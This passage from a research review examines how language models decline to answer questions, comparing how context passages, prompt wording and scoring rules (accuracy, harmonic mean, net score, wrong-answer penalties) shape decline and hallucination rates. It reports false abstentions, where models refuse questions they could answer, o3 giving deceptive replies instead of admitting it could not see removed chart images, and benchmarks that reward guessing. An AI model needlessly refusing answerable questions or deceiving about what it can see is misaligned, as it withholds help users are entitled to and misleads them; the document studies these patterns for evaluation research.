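Ling and colleagues also argue that the model's reasoning often supports the right answer even when its final answer does not. They had a separate language model judge which conclusion the reasoning supported. Adding "Unknown" raised the share of reasoning that missed the right answer only from 34.4% to 37.0%, while the accuracy of the final answers fell from 79.4% to 59.5%. However, for the items the models declined to answer, the reasoning supported the right answer in 40.6% of cases and a wrong one in 37.4%. This difference is small, so the reasoning of many of these models may have ended in a guess.

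The researchers compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 4 at four sizes to see where the habit comes from. Small tuned models chose "Unknown" more often than small base models. As size increased, the rate fell for tuned models and rose for base models, and the gap had largely closed at 26 and 31 billion parameters. In a separate test on Olmo-3-7B, adding the "Unknown" option raised its internal probability most in the version trained on example responses, less in the base model, and least in a version trained from the base model by reinforcement learning alone.

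Ling and colleagues suggest that the tuning examples don't distinguish refusals because a question has no answer from refusals because it is too hard, so the model learns the reply without learning when each reason applies. This is plausible and fits the results for small models. But the base models also chose "Unknown", and the larger ones did so more often, so tuning seems to strengthen an existing tendency.

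The findings are hard to apply to closed-book benchmarks because each logic item came with premises. Ling and colleagues ran the same experiment on multiple-choice questions, including three sets that mainly test knowledge of science, medicine and general academic subjects. There, adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by at most 2.9 points, and the models chose it for no more than 2.5% of questions. The models could already answer most of the questions, which may be why they rarely chose the option. The small models in Rayeed and colleagues' study could answer far fewer and declined much more often. An option to decline may therefore matter more when the questions are hard for the model, but ordinary closed-book questions have no answer options.

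### The same questions with and without text

If a missing passage triggers the reply, models should decline more often with no text than with irrelevant text. Three studies allow a rough comparison. Wen, Howe and Wang tested GPT-4o on answerable questions from their reading datasets, and Rayeed and colleagues gave the small models text about each drug.

The third study, Setiawan's *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), tested three small models on HotpotQA and on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Its "missing" condition supplies five passages on related topics, none of which contains the answer, so it isn't closed-book despite its name. The study also has a true closed-book run, but the prompt for that run asks the model to answer from its own knowledge and abstain if it doesn't know, whereas the main prompts tell it to use only the supplied context.

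The table gives decline rates as percentages. For the drug questions, it covers only those that mention neither the answer nor the broader family the answer belongs to.

| Model and questions | No text | Text without the answer | Text with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SQuAD2 | 40 | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-4o, PubmedQA | 92 | 100 | 30 |
| GPT-4o, BioASQ | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, drugs | 59 | 84 | not tested |
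| OLMo 2 7B, drugs | 11 | 45 | not tested |
| Granite 3.1 8B, drugs | 48 | 75 | not tested |
| Phi-4-mini, Natural Questions | 67 | 73 | 11 |
| Phi-4-mini, HotpotQA | 95 | 97 | 15 |

In every row but one, the model declined more often with an irrelevant passage than with no passage. The exception is BioASQ, a set of yes-or-no questions written by biomedical experts, where an irrelevant passage led GPT-4o to answer "no" instead of declining. The Phi-4-mini rows deserve the least weight, because the prompts differed and the middle column covers only some of the questions.

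The drug questions are the best evidence because Rayeed and colleagues used the same prompt with and without the passage and compared the two answers to each question. Averaged over the three models, irrelevant text raised the decline rate by 28.5 points, cutting correct answers by 9.8 points and wrong ones by 18.8. About a third of the lost answers had been right, although some of those were lucky guesses. On a second set of questions, about which species eat, infest or pollinate others, irrelevant text raised the decline rate by 12.1 points.

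These results count against a simple version of the missing-passage explanation, but they fit a model that tends to treat a question as being about the passage in its prompt, and to decline if the answer isn't there. Without a passage, the model is more likely to answer from memory.

Joren and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that models decline to answer less often when given retrieved text. They suggest that any context at all may make a model more confident. But by their measure, 77.4% of the FreshQA questions came with enough text to answer them, so useful information could explain most of the drop in declined answers on that dataset. In their tests of the small Mistral model, retrieval lowered the decline rate from 29.8% to 11.8% on MuSiQue, another set of multi-step questions, but raised it from 7.6% to 9.2% on HotpotQA.

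An unhelpful passage seems to lower the decline rate mainly when it appears to contain an answer. Setiawan edited passages to support a wrong answer, for example by replacing a singer's name. With five answer-free passages and no instruction about abstaining, Llama 3.1 8B answered 3% of the Natural Questions items. When one of the five passages contained a planted wrong answer, the model answered 83%. Rayeed and colleagues found a weaker effect with partly helpful text. When a page named only a disease's family, such as hyperlipidemia instead of familial hyperlipidemia, the decline rate was 14.7 points higher than in the closed-book setting, about half the increase from irrelevant text. On the species questions, family-level text lowered the decline rate by 2.3 points.

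Removing a helpful passage raises the decline rate, often because the question depends on it. In Wen, Howe and Wang's tests, GPT-4o's decline rate on answerable questions rose by 34.9 to 61.6 points when they removed the right passage. Some of these questions are meaningless without their source. "How many Universal Dependency features are considered?" comes from a dataset of questions about individual computer science papers, and nobody could answer it without knowing which paper it refers to. Other questions make sense alone, but their answer key depends on a single study. An evaluator who counted all these declines as false abstentions would blame the model for a fault in the test.

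Removing the passage can even make a model decline fewer questions. SQuAD2's unanswerable questions are unanswerable because they don't match their paragraph. GPT-4o declined 83.5% of them with the paragraph and 66.9% without it, presumably because it couldn't detect the mismatch.

### What developers ask of an unsure model

Developers' published guidance gives a model no reason to decline just because a passage is missing. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks the outcomes when a model is unsure from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge where relevant, and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also treats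 needless caution as a drawback.

Both documents allow a model to decline when it does not know the answer. A false abstention follows neither document, because the model could have given the answer with a hedge. Benchmarks that count only right answers encourage guessing more than either document does, because they score a wrong answer the same as no answer.

### A test that would isolate the missing passage

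A proper test would start with questions that make sense on their own and whose answers don't change, covering both well-known and obscure facts. The tester would put each question to the same chat model in four ways:

1. the question alone
2. the question below an empty heading, such as "Passage:"
3. the question with an irrelevant passage
4. the question with a passage that contains the answer

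A test of this would have to use the same instruction each time, without mentioning a text or the option to decline. Even offering that option can change the result, and in one test that used TruthfulQA questions without context, models never declined unprompted. The test should allow free-form replies and repeat each question several times.

The tester would then ask the declined questions again without a passage and require an answer. This would separate false abstentions, where the model knew the answer, from real ignorance. If the missing text is the trigger, false abstentions should be more common with the bare question than with an irrelevant passage. An increase with the empty heading would suggest that the model is responding to a gap where text would normally be. If the irrelevant passage produces the most false abstentions, a reading habit is the likelier cause. Similar rates in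 all three conditions would point to a general tendency to decline unfamiliar questions. The passage containing the answer only checks that the model can do the task, because it also supplies any knowledge the model lacks.

Repeating the test with the instruction "answer from your own knowledge" would measure the effect of the prompt's wording. Running it on the matching base model, with a few worked examples to show the format, would show how much chat training adds to the rate of "not enough information" replies.

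None of these studies included the whole test. Rayeed and colleagues came closest, with identical prompts and paired questions, but they gave an explicit option to decline, tested only small models and never pressed the models to answer the questions they had declined. Wen, Howe and Wang included three of the four text conditions, but their prompt referred to documents and offered the word "Unanswerable". Shen Zheng and colleagues' comparison is nearly the one needed to test Xu and colleagues' suspicion, but it lacks decline rates.

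## How each scoring rule treats a declined question

After a grader has labelled every reply correct, incorrect or not attempted, the evaluator turns the three counts into a score. The usual scoring rules differ mainly in how they treat declined questions, and two rules can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### Five scores from the same counts

Suppose a benchmark has N questions. The model attempts A of them, gets C right and W wrong, and declines the remaining N − A. Five scores are in common use:

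- **Accuracy**, C/N, is the share of all questions that the model gets right.
- **Attempted accuracy**, C/A, is the share it gets right among those it tries to answer.
- **The harmonic mean** of these two is an average that stays close to the lower one. It simplifies to 2C/(N + A). Wei and colleagues chose it as a single figure for SimpleQA, and papers often print it as "F-score" or "F1".
- **The net score**, (C − W)/N, takes off a point for each wrong answer.
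- **The wrong share of non-correct replies**, W/(N − C), is the proportion of wrong answers among all the replies that were not right. Lower is better.

In an invented example, two models are each asked 1,000 questions. Model A gets 350 right and 150 wrong, and declines 500. Model B gets 450 right and 530 wrong, and declines 20. If a model's chance of being right on one more question is above the figure in the last column of the table, it improves its score by answering instead of declining.

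| Score | Model A | Model B | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 35.0% | 45.0% | 0% |
| Attempted accuracy | 70.0% | 45.9% | the model's current attempted accuracy |
| Harmonic mean | 46.7% | 45.5% | half the model's current harmonic mean |
| Net score | +20.0 | −8.0 | 50% |
| Wrong share (lower is better) | 23.1% | 96.4% | never |

Model B scores higher on accuracy because a declined question counts the same as a wrong answer, and model B declined very few. Attempted accuracy excludes declined questions, so model A scores much higher. But a model could score 100% on this measure by answering one question correctly and declining the other 999.

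The harmonic mean is a compromise between accuracy on attempted questions and accuracy on all questions. Wei and colleagues give the example of a model that is right on 80% of its attempts, which needs to get only 19% of all questions right to match a model that attempts everything and gets 30% right. They also point out the loophole that a model can raise its harmonic mean by guessing whenever it is more than 50% sure.

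Answering one more question, with probability q of being right, adds an average of 2q to the numerator of the harmonic mean and 1 to the denominator. On average, this raises the score if q is more than C/(N + A), which is half the current harmonic mean. Model A would therefore gain by guessing at any question it had more than a 23.3% chance of getting right. If it guessed at all 500 declined questions and got a quarter of them right, its harmonic mean would rise from 46.7% to 47.5%, while its net score would fall from +20 to −5.

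The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%. Developers have started to report this score. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines fewer closed-book questions than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. As a result, its accuracy is higher but its net score is slightly lower.

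A weakness of the net score is that a model can get 0 by declining every question, which can be a good result on a hard benchmark. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) use the net score as the main index in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 expert-level questions. They acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have come fourth of the 36 they tested, although those models all attempted at least 42% of the questions. Their grader has a fourth label, "partially correct", for answers such as "25" when the reference is 24.8. These answers count towards the total but neither add to the net score nor reduce it.

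Jackson and colleagues also report the wrong share, which they call the hallucination rate and describe as the likelihood of a wrong answer when the model doesn't know the right one. This description assumes that a model never declines a question it could answer. Suppose model A had answered 200 of its declined questions and got them all right. Its wrong share would rise from 150 out of 650 (23.1%) to 150 out of 450 (33.3%), which is a worse score, even though it gave no more wrong answers. False abstentions therefore make a model look better on this measure.

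### How much model A might know

None of the five scores shows how many of the declined questions model A could have answered correctly. If it had to answer every question, it would get 35% right if it lacked the answer to every question it declined, and 85% if every decline was a false abstention. For model B, the limits are 45% and 47%. Model A might therefore be able to answer far more questions correctly than model B, or somewhat fewer. It would need to get only 100 of its 500 declined questions right to reach model B's lower limit of 45%.

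These limits assume that the answers the model gave stay the same. They also count lucky guesses as knowledge, which matters more for model B because it guesses more. Narrowing model A's range requires asking the declined questions again.

If a published result includes the decline rate, readers can work out the range of scores the model could have received had it answered every question. The lower limit is the accuracy, and the upper limit is the accuracy plus the decline rate. If a benchmark publishes only accuracy, readers can't calculate the upper limit or tell whether the score might be much too low.

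### GPT-5 mini and o4-mini

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of questions right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the same rates of right and wrong answers and confirms that neither model could search the web.

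Two other teams have tested the same two models. Haas and colleagues ran them on SimpleQA Verified. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran them on the original SimpleQA twice, first with the question alone and then with a note that only right answers earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure. The table gives percentages of all questions, except the net score, which is in points.

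| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SimpleQA | GPT-5 mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | −4 |
| | o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | −51 |
| Haas and colleagues, SimpleQA Verified | GPT-5 mini | 17.3 | 23.1 | 59.6 | −5.8 |
| | o4-mini | 23.0 | 73.5 | 3.5 | −50.5 |
| Kalai and colleagues, SimpleQA, bare question | GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | −4.8 |
| | o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | −56.2 |
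| Kalai and colleagues, SimpleQA, told to guess | GPT-5 mini | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 | −54.9 |
| | o4-mini | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 | −59.1 |

In the three tests without the added note, GPT-5 mini has a far better net score than o4-mini but lower accuracy, so accuracy alone would suggest that GPT-5 mini, the newer model, knew slightly less. Like the net score, the harmonic mean favours GPT-5 mini, by 29.7% to 24.1% on OpenAI's figures and by 24.6% to 23.4% in Haas and colleagues' test.

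In the last test, when both models guessed at nearly everything, GPT-5 mini's accuracy was higher than o4-mini's by only 1.6 points, but the difference was statistically significant. o4-mini's lead with the bare question was also significant, but it seems to have come from o4-mini's readiness to guess.

Reports can also use the same name for different scores. OpenAI's system card gives GPT-5 mini a "hallucination rate" of 26% on SimpleQA, which is its wrong answers divided by all questions. By Jackson and colleagues' definition of the term, the rate would be 33%. For o4-mini, the two figures are 75% and 99%. Hallucination rates from different reports are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

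### Leaving declined questions out

An evaluator who drops the declined questions and scores the rest is measuring attempted accuracy, even if they present it as the model's score on the benchmark. Attempted accuracy overstates what the model would score on the full set if the declined questions were harder for it than the others, which is likely when a model declines what it doesn't know.

The size of the error depends on how many questions the model declined and how much harder they were:

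error = (share declined) × (attempted accuracy − accuracy on the declined questions if the model had to answer them)

Model A declined half the questions, and its attempted accuracy is 70%. Suppose it would get 20% of the declined questions right. It would then score 45% on the full set, the same as model B. Its attempted accuracy overstates that score by 0.5 × (70 − 20), or 25 points.

Kalai and colleagues' two runs of GPT-5 mini can be used to estimate how often a model would be right on the questions it declines. Given only the question, the model was right on 43% of its attempts. When the prompt also asked it to guess, it attempted almost every question and scored 21.8%. The share of declined questions fell by 61.7 points, but the share of right answers rose by only 5.8 points, so it got roughly 9% of the newly attempted questions right. This estimate is rough because the new instruction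 may also have changed some of the other answers, but the declined questions were clearly much harder for the model.

This also suggests that GPT-5 mini could not have correctly answered most of the SimpleQA questions it declined. Based on the first run alone, its score if it had to answer every question could have been between 16.0% and 79.2%, and the second run put it near the bottom of that range. SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one of several OpenAI models got wrong, so declining them is unusually well justified. On an easier benchmark, more of the declines might be false abstentions.

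Dropping declined questions could also leave the score roughly right or make it too low. If a model declines for a reason unrelated to difficulty, such as a prompt that refers to a missing passage, the declined questions might be no harder than the rest, or even easier. GPT-3.5-turbo, for instance, declined to name the author of *Finity's End* on copyright grounds.

Dropping declined questions also makes models harder to compare. Each model declines different questions, so each is scored on a different set, and the most cautious model probably gets the easiest one. Scoring the models only on questions they all attempted would make the set the same, but the evaluator would still lose most of the hard questions.

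### When declining counts as right, or as wrong

Some benchmarks give declined questions full marks. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, counts a reply as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that always replied "I have no comment" would therefore get a perfect score for truthfulness. In the notation above, truthfulness is (N − W)/N, or 85% for model A and 47% for model B. These are also the upper limits on what the two models might know, so the rule treats every declined question as if the model knew the answer. TruthfulQA also scores whether replies are informative, and a truthfulness figure is hard to interpret without that second score.

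In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) tested 15 models on 90 questions from four statistics exams and scored the 73 multiple-choice ones. If a model recognised that it needed information it couldn't access, they labelled the reply "no conclusion" and scored it as wrong. The missing information was usually in an image, which the models received but could not always interpret.

In other cases, the information really was missing. Seven questions on a high-school exam depended on a result from an earlier question, but McGee and colleagues sent each question separately, without that result. They call these questions unanswerable in their set-up. "No conclusion" was the best possible reply, but it scored nothing, while a lucky guess would have scored a point. At least four of the seven must have been multiple-choice, since the exam had only three questions of any other kind.

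Models with the same score under this rule can differ widely in how many wrong answers they give. Four models tied at 49 right answers out of 73. Of these, GPT-5 gave 7 wrong answers, 14 replies of "no conclusion" and 3 blanks. Claude 4 gave 16 wrong answers, and Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.4-nano gave 19 each. The most accurate model, Grok 4.3, got 57 right and 16 wrong and never declined. Ranking by net score would move GPT-5 from joint eighth to second, just ahead of Grok 4.3.

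McGee and colleagues also scored a question as wrong if a content filter or connection fault prevented a reply. Gemini 2.0 lost 15 of its 73 questions this way and came last, so some of the gap between it and the other models may not reflect its ability in statistics. The researchers report wrong answers, "no conclusion" replies and blanks separately for each model, so readers can recalculate the scores under a different rule.

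Admitting that an image is missing scored zero in the statistics study, but it was the right reply in a test described in OpenAI's system card. OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, and measured how often a model gave a deceptive reply instead of admitting that it could not see the chart. The older o3 model gave deceptive replies 87% of the time, and gpt-5-thinking did so 9% of the time.

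A similar dispute arose in 2026 when Anthropic's safety filters blocked some test questions given to Claude Fable 5. Evaluators disagreed about whether to count these as failures or let the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answer them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond with Opus 4.8's answers included and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures.

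### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

The best-known criticism of plain accuracy comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which argues in three steps that right-or-wrong scoring helps keep models making things up.

When a wrong answer and a declined question both score zero, declining is never the best choice, because at least one possible answer always has some chance of being right. For example, if a model has no information about a person's birthday, it has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point by naming a date and no chance by declining. Over thousands of questions, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that declines when it is unsure.

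In a survey of ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a model rate replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so a made-up answer may still score higher than an admission of not knowing. Four of the ten benchmarks use a language model to grade at least some answers. Such graders occasionally accept a wrong answer, which slightly increases the expected score from guessing.

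Third, developers use benchmark scores to choose training data and methods and to decide which models to release, so behavior that raises scores tends to persist. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who are always sitting an exam. They conclude that new benchmarks for hallucination won't help much while the main ones still reward guessing, because a developer who reduces guessing will get lower scores on most of the benchmarks people look at.

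The first step is a proof, and the second is easy to check. The third is plausible but harder to establish, since neither the 2025 paper nor its 2026 successor includes an experiment that trains a model under different scoring rules to see whether its behaviour changes. Developers clearly respond to other pressures too, because if they cared only about accuracy, their models would hardly ever give non-committal replies. OpenAI says it worked to reduce made-up facts in GPT-5, and it released a small model that declined half of the SimpleQA questions and scored slightly below its predecessor on accuracy.

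Under right-or-wrong scoring, a model that declines a question it could have answered (a false abstention) loses a point it would probably have won. It loses almost nothing by declining a question it has no information about, because its guess would probably have been wrong. This scoring rule therefore penalises false abstentions much more heavily than justified ones, which is reasonable if the aim is to reward useful answers.

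### Charging for wrong answers and saying so

The usual remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a decline earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A model with probability q of being right can expect q − (1 − q)L points from answering, so answering beats declining only if q is greater than L/(1 + L). An evaluator who wants models to answer only when their probability of being right is above t can therefore set L = t/(1 − t).

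| Confidence threshold t | Penalty L | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 35 | 45 |
| 50% | 1 | 20 | −8 |
| 75% | 3 | −10 | −114 |
| 90% | 9 | −100 | −432 |

Scores are in points per 100 questions. The first row is plain accuracy and the second is the net score. The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2. The formula gives 3, which the 2026 paper uses.

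A model's total is positive only if its attempted accuracy is above the threshold, so model A, at 70%, falls below zero in the third row. The two models swap places at a penalty of about 0.26 points. With OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 mini and o4-mini, the order changes at only 0.04 points, so o4-mini leads only when wrong answers carry little or no penalty.

Several national exams use penalties of this kind or once did, and Wei and colleagues suggested a fixed penalty for SimpleQA, though they said its size would be somewhat arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should include the rule. Students who lose marks for wrong answers normally know this before they start, whereas a model taking a benchmark usually gets only the question and has to behave the same way whether a mistake loses no points or nine.

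In their 2026 *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues call questions that state their scoring rule "open rubric". For the net score, the added text states that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. For plain accuracy, the text states that only fully correct answers earn credit, "so make your best guess if unsure". An evaluator can also express a penalty as a reward for declining. With a 75% threshold, a right answer earns 1 point, a decline 0.75 and a wrong answer 0. This ranks models in the same order as a 3-point penalty for wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues used it in their main experiment because they find it easier to understand.

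Stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question also allows a single model, in principle, to do best under every penalty by declining more often as the penalty rises. If the penalty is hidden, no model can suit every evaluator, because one that declines often will do well under a large penalty and badly when there is none. Evaluators can check whether a model adjusts to the stated penalty by running the same questions with several penalties.

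### What the *Nature* experiment found

Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on four models, using all the SimpleQA questions, to see whether each scoring rule would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing made-up answers. With this method, the model answers each question twice and checks whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it replies "I don't know".

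The table shows accuracy in per cent, with and without this check. In the last two columns, the model was prompted to make its best guess.

| Model | Bare question | Bare question, with check | Told to guess | Told to guess, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 71 | 73 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 50 | 51 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 49 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 46 | 47 |

When the prompt contained only the question, the check reduced wrong answers but also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The check raised accuracy slightly for all four models when the prompt asked for a guess. Kalai and colleagues conclude that stated scoring encourages developers to adopt the check and that ordinary accuracy discourages it.

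The comparison isn't entirely even, because the check worked differently when the prompt asked for a guess. Declining was pointless in that case, so when the model's two answers disagreed, it picked the better one instead of declining. The small gains in the last column therefore come from choosing between two attempts, and they don't show that a method for declining more often improves accuracy.

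The penalty for wrong answers favoured more careful models even when the models weren't told about it. When the researchers deducted 1 point for each wrong answer but gave the models only the question, adding the original check still improved every score. GPT-5, for example, went from 5 to 28 points per 100 questions. When the rule was stated, GPT-5 started higher, at 18, and rose to 30 with the check.

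Without any check, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt asked for a guess, while the other three models' accuracy barely changed. Some of the extra correct answers were probably lucky. But most SimpleQA answers are names, dates and numbers, which are hard to guess, so Claude had probably been declining a fair number of questions on which it had at least partial information. A table of plain accuracy would have put it 12 points behind GPT-5 and Grok 4, although the gap was only 3 or 4 points when all the models were prompted to guess.

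### Objections to stated scoring

Kalai and colleagues raise some objections themselves. People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering, so a test that does is less like ordinary use. A question without that instruction can also test whether a model works out for itself how much a mistake would matter, as it should when someone asks about the load limit of a lift. And the three grades don't cover a reply such as "I would guess 1912", which may be more useful than a flat answer or a refusal.

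A stated penalty also tests more than knowledge, because a model has to estimate its own chance of being right and decline when the estimate is below the threshold, such as 75%. The four models in the experiment were poor at this. They generally declined more often as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all of them scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. A low score at these penalties shows that a model is overconfident, but that model may still know more than one with a higher score.

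Rewarding declines has a drawback that Kalai and colleagues don't discuss at length. False abstentions earn the same credit as declines on questions the model couldn't have answered correctly. With half a point for each decline, model A would earn 250 points for its 500 declined questions whether it could have answered none of them correctly or all of them. This is acceptable if the score is meant to show how far people can rely on the model's answers, but it is a poor way to measure what the model learned in training.

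The version with no penalty suits that purpose best, since it gives the model no reason to decline. It cut GPT-5 mini's decline rate on SimpleQA from 63.2% to 1.5%, so very few questions remained where the model might have known the answer but not given it. It also adds an instruction that the original benchmark did not have, so the resulting accuracy shouldn't go in the same table as scores from the bare question.

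## How much the wording of the prompt changes the decline rate

When Kalai and colleagues added a note to the prompt asking for a guess, GPT-5 mini almost never declined SimpleQA questions. In other experiments, adding a sentence or two made models that had answered nearly every question decline nearly every one. The decline rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and for this reason, in 2026 Epoch AI changed how it asks SimpleQA Verified questions.

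### Epoch AI's new instruction

Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks on many models and publishes the scores, used to ask the 1,000 questions with nothing added. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Epoch reports the share of all questions answered correctly, so Haiku 4.5 could not have scored above 18%, nor Sonnet 4.5 above 36%.

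On 27 August 2026, Epoch began adding after each question an anti-abstention instruction, which is a short request to guess instead of replying "I don't know". Generality Labs had recommended the change and helped develop the wording. To choose among nine candidate instructions, Epoch tested 12 models on all 1,000 questions with each candidate and with no instruction, collecting about 120,000 replies.

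The wording Epoch chose begins "This is a guessing game, not a test". It then tells the model that a wrong answer carries no penalty and that the user would find an uncertain guess far more useful than "I don't know", and asks for a "single best guess". The word "single" probably helps with grading, because SimpleQA Verified's grader gives no credit for a list of candidates. It is hard to tell which of the other parts matters most, because Epoch's note on the change doesn't give results for the eight wordings Epoch rejected.

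Across the models Epoch reran with the instruction, the average decline rate fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch retired the scores measured without it.

Epoch's note gives no accuracy figures from before and after the change, so it is unclear how many of the new answers were right. Earlier results suggest that the share could be small. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to guess on the original SimpleQA, it got roughly 9% of the newly attempted questions right. At that rate, Haiku 4.5 would gain about 7 points of accuracy from the 820 questions it had declined. It could gain much more if many of those declines were false abstentions.

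Epoch's scores are now also harder to compare with those on Google's official leaderboard. Google ranks models by the harmonic mean, which, unlike accuracy, can reward declining. Epoch prefers accuracy because it is easier to interpret, although its documentation describes declining as more desirable than answering wrongly. Models decline so few questions under the new instruction that this conflict hardly arises.

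### What one extra line can do

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compares wordings in more detail, across 20 open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Moon asked each model 500 short factual questions, half from the trivia set TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. The averages below are for 12 versions of four small models, saved at successive stages of training. The "75% rule" is Kalai and colleagues' stated scoring rule with a confidence threshold of 75%.

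| Prompt | Average decline rate |
|---|---|
| No rule | 4% |
| No rule, but reply only with an answer or "I abstain" | 54% |
| 75% rule | 20% |
| 75% rule, stated as point penalties | 24% |
| 75% rule, in two other paraphrases | 35% and 10% |
| 75% rule, with a request for a short reply | 9% |
| 75% rule, but reply only with an answer or "I abstain" | 91% |
| Permission to abstain, with no threshold | 55% |

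The line that offered "I abstain" as a reply had by far the largest effect on the decline rate. It also restricted the format of the reply, and the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the format from the effect of naming the option. But the request for a short reply also restricted the format, and it lowered the rate, so the models seem to have abstained more because the option was named. Adding "Unknown" to true-or-false items has a similar effect.

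It is surprising that the request for brevity has an effect, since it has nothing to do with guessing. But a model that has to reply in a few words has less room to explain why it can't answer. Lee and colleagues may have benefited from a similar effect in 2023, when they told GPT-3.5-turbo to follow the pattern of the example answers.

Raising the threshold in the rule from 50% to 90% changed the average decline rate by less than one percentage point when the prompt included the "I abstain" line. Without the line, the higher threshold lowered the rate by 5.5 points, although a model following the rule would decline at least as often at 90% as at 50%. The larger commercial models that Kalai and colleagues tested generally declined more as the threshold rose, so Moon's result may be specific to smaller models.

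The size of the effect also varied greatly between models. With no rule in the prompt, the "I abstain" line raised the decline rate of OLMo 2 7B from 1% to 81%, but that of Microsoft's Phi-4 only from 6% to 18%. Evaluators therefore can't use a standard correction to convert scores from one prompt to another.

Many of the extra declines were false abstentions. At a threshold of 50%, the "I abstain" line led OLMo 3 7B to decline 483 of the 500 questions. When Moon told the same model never to abstain, it answered about 155 of those 483 (32%) correctly.

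### Telling a model to decline

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of telling models to decline PopQA questions when unsure. With a plain request for an answer, GPT-5 mini declined 3% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite declined 0.1%. When the prompt told them to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the rates rose to 71% and 30%. Llama 3 8B answered nearly every question under the plain prompt but declined 99.8% when given the "I don't know" instruction.

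For GPT-5 mini, the instruction cut the share of wrong answers from 53% to 22% among the questions it still answered. But when Zong and colleagues then required an answer to each declined question, those questions accounted for 53% of all the right answers GPT-5 mini could give, compared with 16% for Gemini. Some of these were lucky guesses, though luck can't explain many of the right answers to questions with no answer options.

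Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, ran a similar test with 100 TruthfulQA questions, leaving the space for a supporting text empty. By default, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo never declined. When instructed to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini declined all 100 questions, and GPT-3.5-turbo declined 62.

The zeros may understate how often models declined, because Hintsanen counted a reply as an abstention only if it began with "abstain", a word a model would be unlikely to use unless instructed to. An ordinary "I do not have enough information" would have counted as an answer. In a smaller test in the same paper, which used different questions, GPT-4o-mini with no special instruction declined nine of ten questions whose context was empty or lacked the answer.

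The 100% figures aren't evidence of ignorance either. The models had no text and were told to abstain without evidence, so following the instructions meant declining even when they knew the answer. Hintsanen designed the test to measure whether a model obeys such an instruction, and counted every answer as a hallucination, even if it was true. The instruction also made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each decline one out of ten questions that came with enough text to answer them.

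Researchers have also tried to control the decline rate by degrees. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, wrote six prompts that ask for more or less caution and gave them to three small models. These are the decline rates on TriviaQA, in per cent:

| Instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline only if completely uncertain | 3.3 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
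| Decline if you don't have the information | 6.8 | 10.6 | 6.1 |
| Decline if you lack enough information or confidence | 11.5 | 10.5 | 32.0 |
| Decline if you have any doubt | 26.1 | 9.6 | 14.1 |
| Decline at the slightest doubt (two prompts) | 16.0 and 42.3 | 25.4 and 24.7 | 30.8 and 19.4 |

The mildest prompt gave the lowest decline rate for every model, and did so again on Natural Questions. Beyond that, stricter wording did not reliably raise the rate. Qwen's rate was almost the same under the middle three prompts, and Mistral declined more than twice as often when the prompt mentioned that it might lack confidence as when the prompt mentioned "any doubt". The paper also prints identical text for the two strictest prompts, although their results for Llama are 26 points apart, so at least one of the texts is probably a misprint.

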